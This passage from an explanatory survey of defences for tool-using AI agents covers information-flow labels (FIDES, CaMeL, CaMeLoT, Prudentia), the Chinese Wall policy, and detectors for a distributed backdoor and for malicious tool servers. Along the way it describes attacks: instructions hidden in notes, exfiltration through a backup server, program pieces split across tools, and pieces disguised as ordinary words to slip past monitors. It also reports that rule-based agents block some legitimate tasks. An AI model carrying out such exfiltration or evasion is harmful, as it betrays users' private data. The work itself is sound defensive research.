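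To limit label creep, FIDES keeps some data out of the model's context. If a tool result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the result and gives the model only a name for it, such as `#search_notes_0`. The model can pass this name to `write_file` without reading the note. If the model needs information from the note, it can send a question to another language model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label, so a rule can allow answers that carry at most one bit.

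The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows of data. Suppose the agent reads in a note that the house sale has collapsed and calls a removal company's `cancel_van()` tool, which has no inputs. The call contains nothing from the note but still reveals the news. Hughie's signal to Louie and Dewey was also an indirect flow, since only the choice of message carried the secret. Costa and colleagues left such flows out because preventing them would essentially mean that once the agent had read anything secret, it could make no call with effects that outsiders can observe.

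FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o without attacks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

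Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% without rules to 42% with rules added to the ordinary agent, and to 50% with FIDES. The rules are meant to block some of these tasks. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is also how an attacker would take control. Other failures came from GPT-4o misusing the stored names. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks.

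No attack in the benchmark succeeded against the agent with the rules, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent. This result depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real host has no list of the fields attacks will use. They also stored data outside the context only when it was untrusted, never because it was private. The completion rates therefore don't show how keeping private notes from the model would affect task completion.

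### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one language model turns the user's request into a short program before any tool runs. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a rule written as a Python function checks the inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

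For the notes example, the program might be:

```
note = search_notes("house sale")
write_file("house-sale.txt", note)
run_backup()
```

An instruction hidden in the note can't add a fourth line, because the first model finished the program before any tool returned the note. This would stop many opportunistic attacks. But these three lines already contain the leak, and the first model could write them in response to an honest request.

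The rules for each call can also easily miss it, because writing a private note to a local folder looks allowed and `run_backup` has no inputs to check. The host could solve this by listing everyone with access to the upload address as a reader of the folder. That list depends on which other servers the user has installed, since the folder would be private on a machine without the backup server.

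The host could also use a rule about the order of calls. *CaMeLoT* adds a model checker that examines the whole program before it runs. One of the kinds of rule it supports forbids one call at any time after another:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{write\_file} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AG}\,\neg\,\text{run\_backup}).$$

Here $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point of every possible run", so the rule forbids the program from running the backup at any time after it writes a file. This would stop the leak, but it would also stop the backup of a shopping list, because *CaMeLoT* leaves reader lists to the checks CaMeL makes while the program runs.

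In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe variants of a program for a security analyst's assistant, most of them with steps missing or in the wrong order. *CaMeLoT* caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the test's seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows that rules about order can catch unsafe programs that the simplified version misses, but it doesn't measure how often a host would need such rules.

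Their comparison on AgentDojo also shows that CaMeL can block legitimate tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks and blocked 26. In the other 22, the program didn't accomplish what the user wanted. The researchers did not run the same model without CaMeL, so it is unclear how many of those 22 failures CaMeL caused.

A host could get similar protection with less overhead by restricting which programs and network services the agent can use. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an attacker can still send private data in a plausible message if such a sandbox permits email. Rules about where data came from can distinguish that message from a harmless one.

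### Asking instead of blocking

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to rule-based agents. An ordinary agent often asks the user to approve each consequential call, but benchmarks don't count these interruptions. A host with labels has to ask only about calls its rules cannot clear.

The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the model the rules and current labels, so that the model can plan around them. It also lets the user approve untrusted data once instead of approving every call that follows from it. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the user answers one question rather than ten. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and it completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

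The researchers chose not to offer a general approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. The user would therefore still be asked about uploading the house-sale note. The researchers also assumed that a person would grant the approvals they counted, so the results don't show whether users would refuse a harmful upload. Users may read each question more carefully when there are fewer of them, but the researchers did not test this.

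### The Chinese Wall

Rules that depend on what someone has already read are older than language models. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash published *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, which describes a formal rule for consultants who advise competing companies. The rule groups files by company and places competitors in the same conflict class. A consultant may choose any bank's files first, but may not open another bank's files after reading them. The consultant may still open an oil company's files because oil companies and banks are in different classes.

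Restrictions on reading are not enough to keep a bank's plans from a competitor's consultant. Suppose one consultant works for Bank A and an oil company, and another works for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first copies Bank A's plans into the oil company's files, the second can read them there, though neither has opened both banks' files. Brewer and Nash therefore also barred consultants from writing to one company's files after reading another company's confidential data.

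The oil company's files have the same role as the shared folder in the notes example. A host could put the notes and backup servers in one conflict class, which would bar an agent from using both in the same conversation. But the agent could still write the note to the folder in one conversation and run the backup in another. To prevent this, the host has to restrict write access to the folder or keep a label on the folder between conversations. *SPA* (2026) addresses the wider problem of agents that retain information from one request to the next.

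The writing rule is restrictive. A consultant who has read confidential files from two companies can no longer write to either company's files, much as an agent that has read enough private data can no longer send anything. FIDES does not include a Chinese Wall, but Costa and colleagues note that a host could extend its checks to the full history of labelled messages and calls, which a Chinese Wall requires.

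### Early detection of a distributed backdoor

A monitor without reliable labels can look for statistical signs of an attack. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an attack that splits a hidden program between tools. Several hostile tools return genuine results, each with one piece of the program attached. After the agents finish, a separate component collects the pieces, joins them and runs the program. This is closer to deliberate collusion than most experiments with agents, because the attack needs all the pieces and several tools supply them.

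The system had a manager agent and three sub-agents. The researchers used five language models and two tool environments, one with a database of employees, projects and salaries and the other with weather, news and geography services. The 2,082 recorded runs averaged 14 steps. No piece appeared in 1,101 runs, pieces appeared but the attack failed in 553, and the attack succeeded in 428.

The best detector flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in the run. It also flagged 1.1% of the runs without any pieces. The false-alarm rate across all safe runs was 27.6%, because failed attacks were counted as safe and the detector flagged about 80% of them, though a host looking for hostile tools would want those alarms.

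The researchers then tested which signals the detectors needed. The original pieces looked random and made the tool results noticeably longer. In a second version, they replaced the pieces in the recorded runs with ordinary English words. The table gives the share of successful attacks caught when the detector was set to flag about 1% of runs without pieces, and the median step of the first alarm.

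| What the detector used | Random-looking pieces | Pieces in ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Latest result only, with its length | 100% (step 1) | 77.8% (step 5) |
| Latest result only, without its length | 93.7% (step 2) | 30.4% (step 5) |
| Whole run so far, with lengths | 99.3% (step 1) | 65.2% (step 5) |
| Whole run so far, without lengths | 99.5% (step 1) | 44.4% (step 6) |

For random-looking pieces, a monitor that reads one result at a time works about as well as one that reads the whole run. The first row suggests that a good check on a single server would catch this attack. Reading earlier steps helped only when the pieces looked like ordinary words and the detector could not use length. Even then, the effect depended on the tools. Reading the whole run improved detection for all five models in the database environment, but reduced it for four of the five in the environment with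 weather, news and geography.

The alarm also came later without the length signal. In a separate test with pieces written in ordinary words and a looser alarm setting, a detector that used length raised its first alarm a median of six steps after the first piece arrived. Without length, it took ten steps, and it raised an alarm before the last piece arrived in only 22.3% of successful attacks. A small language model trained on the recorded text typically raised the alarm at the step where the first piece appeared.

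Detectors trained in one environment often failed in the other. The F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. For random-looking pieces, a statistical detector had an F1 score of 0.886 when trained and tested on both environments together. It scored 0 when trained on the weather, news and geography services and tested on the database, and 0.647 in the opposite direction. The trained language model scored 0.531 and 0.639 on the same two tests.

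The statistical detector still tended to rank attacked runs above safe ones in the new environment, but its alarm threshold was wrong for the different kind of text there. A host would have to recalibrate such a detector for its own servers, and perhaps again whenever the user adds one.

General-purpose safety detectors performed worse. AgentDoG, a language model trained to recognise unsafe behaviour, flagged 91.8% of all runs. Two small language models, given only a prompt to judge the runs, caught 1.2% and 56.3% of the successful attacks. The agents were behaving normally, so the detectors had no suspicious behaviour to find.

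That is also a problem for detecting colluding servers. In the notes example, the servers exchange ordinary text during a normal request. The successful detectors recognised foreign material in tool results, but the note isn't foreign. The detectors' early warnings were useful because the host could stop the run before the pieces reached the component that joined them. If two servers join data on their own machines, the host cannot stop them after the last call.

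### Connor and one server's stated purpose

Connor, the detector presented in *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), looks for a mismatch between what a server is supposed to do and what it does. It first checks the server's launch settings for malicious commands and works out what each tool is meant to do. It then calls the tools in a simulated host and compares each step with the tool's intended function. It can stop at the first deviation, and it tracks sequences of steps because an attack may become apparent only after several.

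On its developers' test set, Connor reached an F1 score of 94.6%, higher than three existing detectors. The researchers also ran it on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces and found two malicious ones. Nobody knows how many malicious servers that collection contained, so the second test does not give a miss rate.

Connor would have a good chance of detecting Croce and South's weather server, because a forecast does not require the user's bank balance. It might also detect the opportunistic version of the backup server, whose description includes an instruction to collect private notes first. But in the coordinated version, all three servers perform only their stated functions, so there is no deviation for Connor to detect.

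The researchers left attacks between servers to future work because they considered them largely an extension of the mechanism behind attacks within one server. That is reasonable for a hostile server that manipulates the model into misusing another server. It doesn't hold when all the servers do what they claim, because comparing their calls with their stated functions then doesn't help. Comparing the calls with the user's request would not expose them either if, as in the notes example, the request makes the upload look natural.

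### Joining data outside the host

If one owner runs a calendar server and a contacts server that seem to have different publishers, a monitor at the host cannot see the owner combine their data. Suppose the user asks the agent to book a medical appointment, and the calendar server receives the time and the clinic's name. Later, the user asks the agent to update an address book entry, and the contacts server receives the user's name, employer and telephone number. Each server needs the data it receives to do its job, but the owner can combine the records to learn who is visiting the clinic and where they work.

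The host's log would be identical whether one owner ran the servers and combined their data or separate owners ran them and shared nothing, so any monitor that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. Taint tracking doesn't help, because the user has permitted each transfer and the owner combines the data on its own machines.

The owner needs some way to match the two records. An email address or account name is enough, but the timing of requests can also work. Suppose each server has the same 10,000 users, each user makes 20 requests a day at random times, and this agent often contacts both servers within the same second. The chance that a particular other user makes a request in a given second is about 20 in 86,400, or 1 in 4,320. About two other users will match any one request by coincidence, but the expected number who match two requests is

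$$\frac{10{,}000}{4{,}320^2} \approx 0.0005.$$

Two matches are therefore usually enough to identify the user. Real requests cluster at certain times of day, so the owner might need a few more. Replacing email addresses with a different random name for each server makes the matching harder but doesn't prevent it.

The host can still limit what each owner receives in total. Let $S_o$ be the servers that belong to owner $o$, and let $D(s)$ be the kinds of data that server $s$ has received. The owner then has

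$$D(o) = \bigcup_{s \in S_o} D(s).$$

Before each call, the host adds the new data to its record of what the owner has received and checks whether the result contains a combination that the user has prohibited, such as medical appointments together with an employer's name. Ordinary reader lists can't do this, even if they name owners instead of servers, because the owner may be allowed to receive appointments and employers' names separately, so each transfer passes. The rule must depend on earlier transfers, as it does in the Chinese Wall. The host must also keep the record between conversations, because the owner can keep the data indefinitely.

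This limit works only if the host knows who owns each server. Verified publisher identities help, and so do the signs of common control that investigators use, such as a shared private domain. The host could treat all the remaining unverified publishers as one owner. It would then miss no hidden connection among them, but it would often restrict unrelated servers. A user might accept this for medical or financial data and use a looser rule for everything else.

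Sending each server less data also reduces what an owner of several servers can combine. The calendar server may need only the time of the appointment, not the name of the clinic. A contacts server that runs on the user's machine without network access can't send anything to its publisher, provided the host enforces the restriction and no other server passes its data on.

An investigator who suspects a remote calendar server and a remote contacts server of sharing data could plant a canary in two parts, giving the first an invented appointment and the second an invented employer for the same fictitious person. If a marketing email or a leaked database later connects that person's appointment with that employer, and no other party received both parts, someone has combined data from the two servers. The investigator would still have to find out whether the owners shared it deliberately or a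 thief stole it from both. If the two parts never appear together, the owners may still have combined the records and kept them private.
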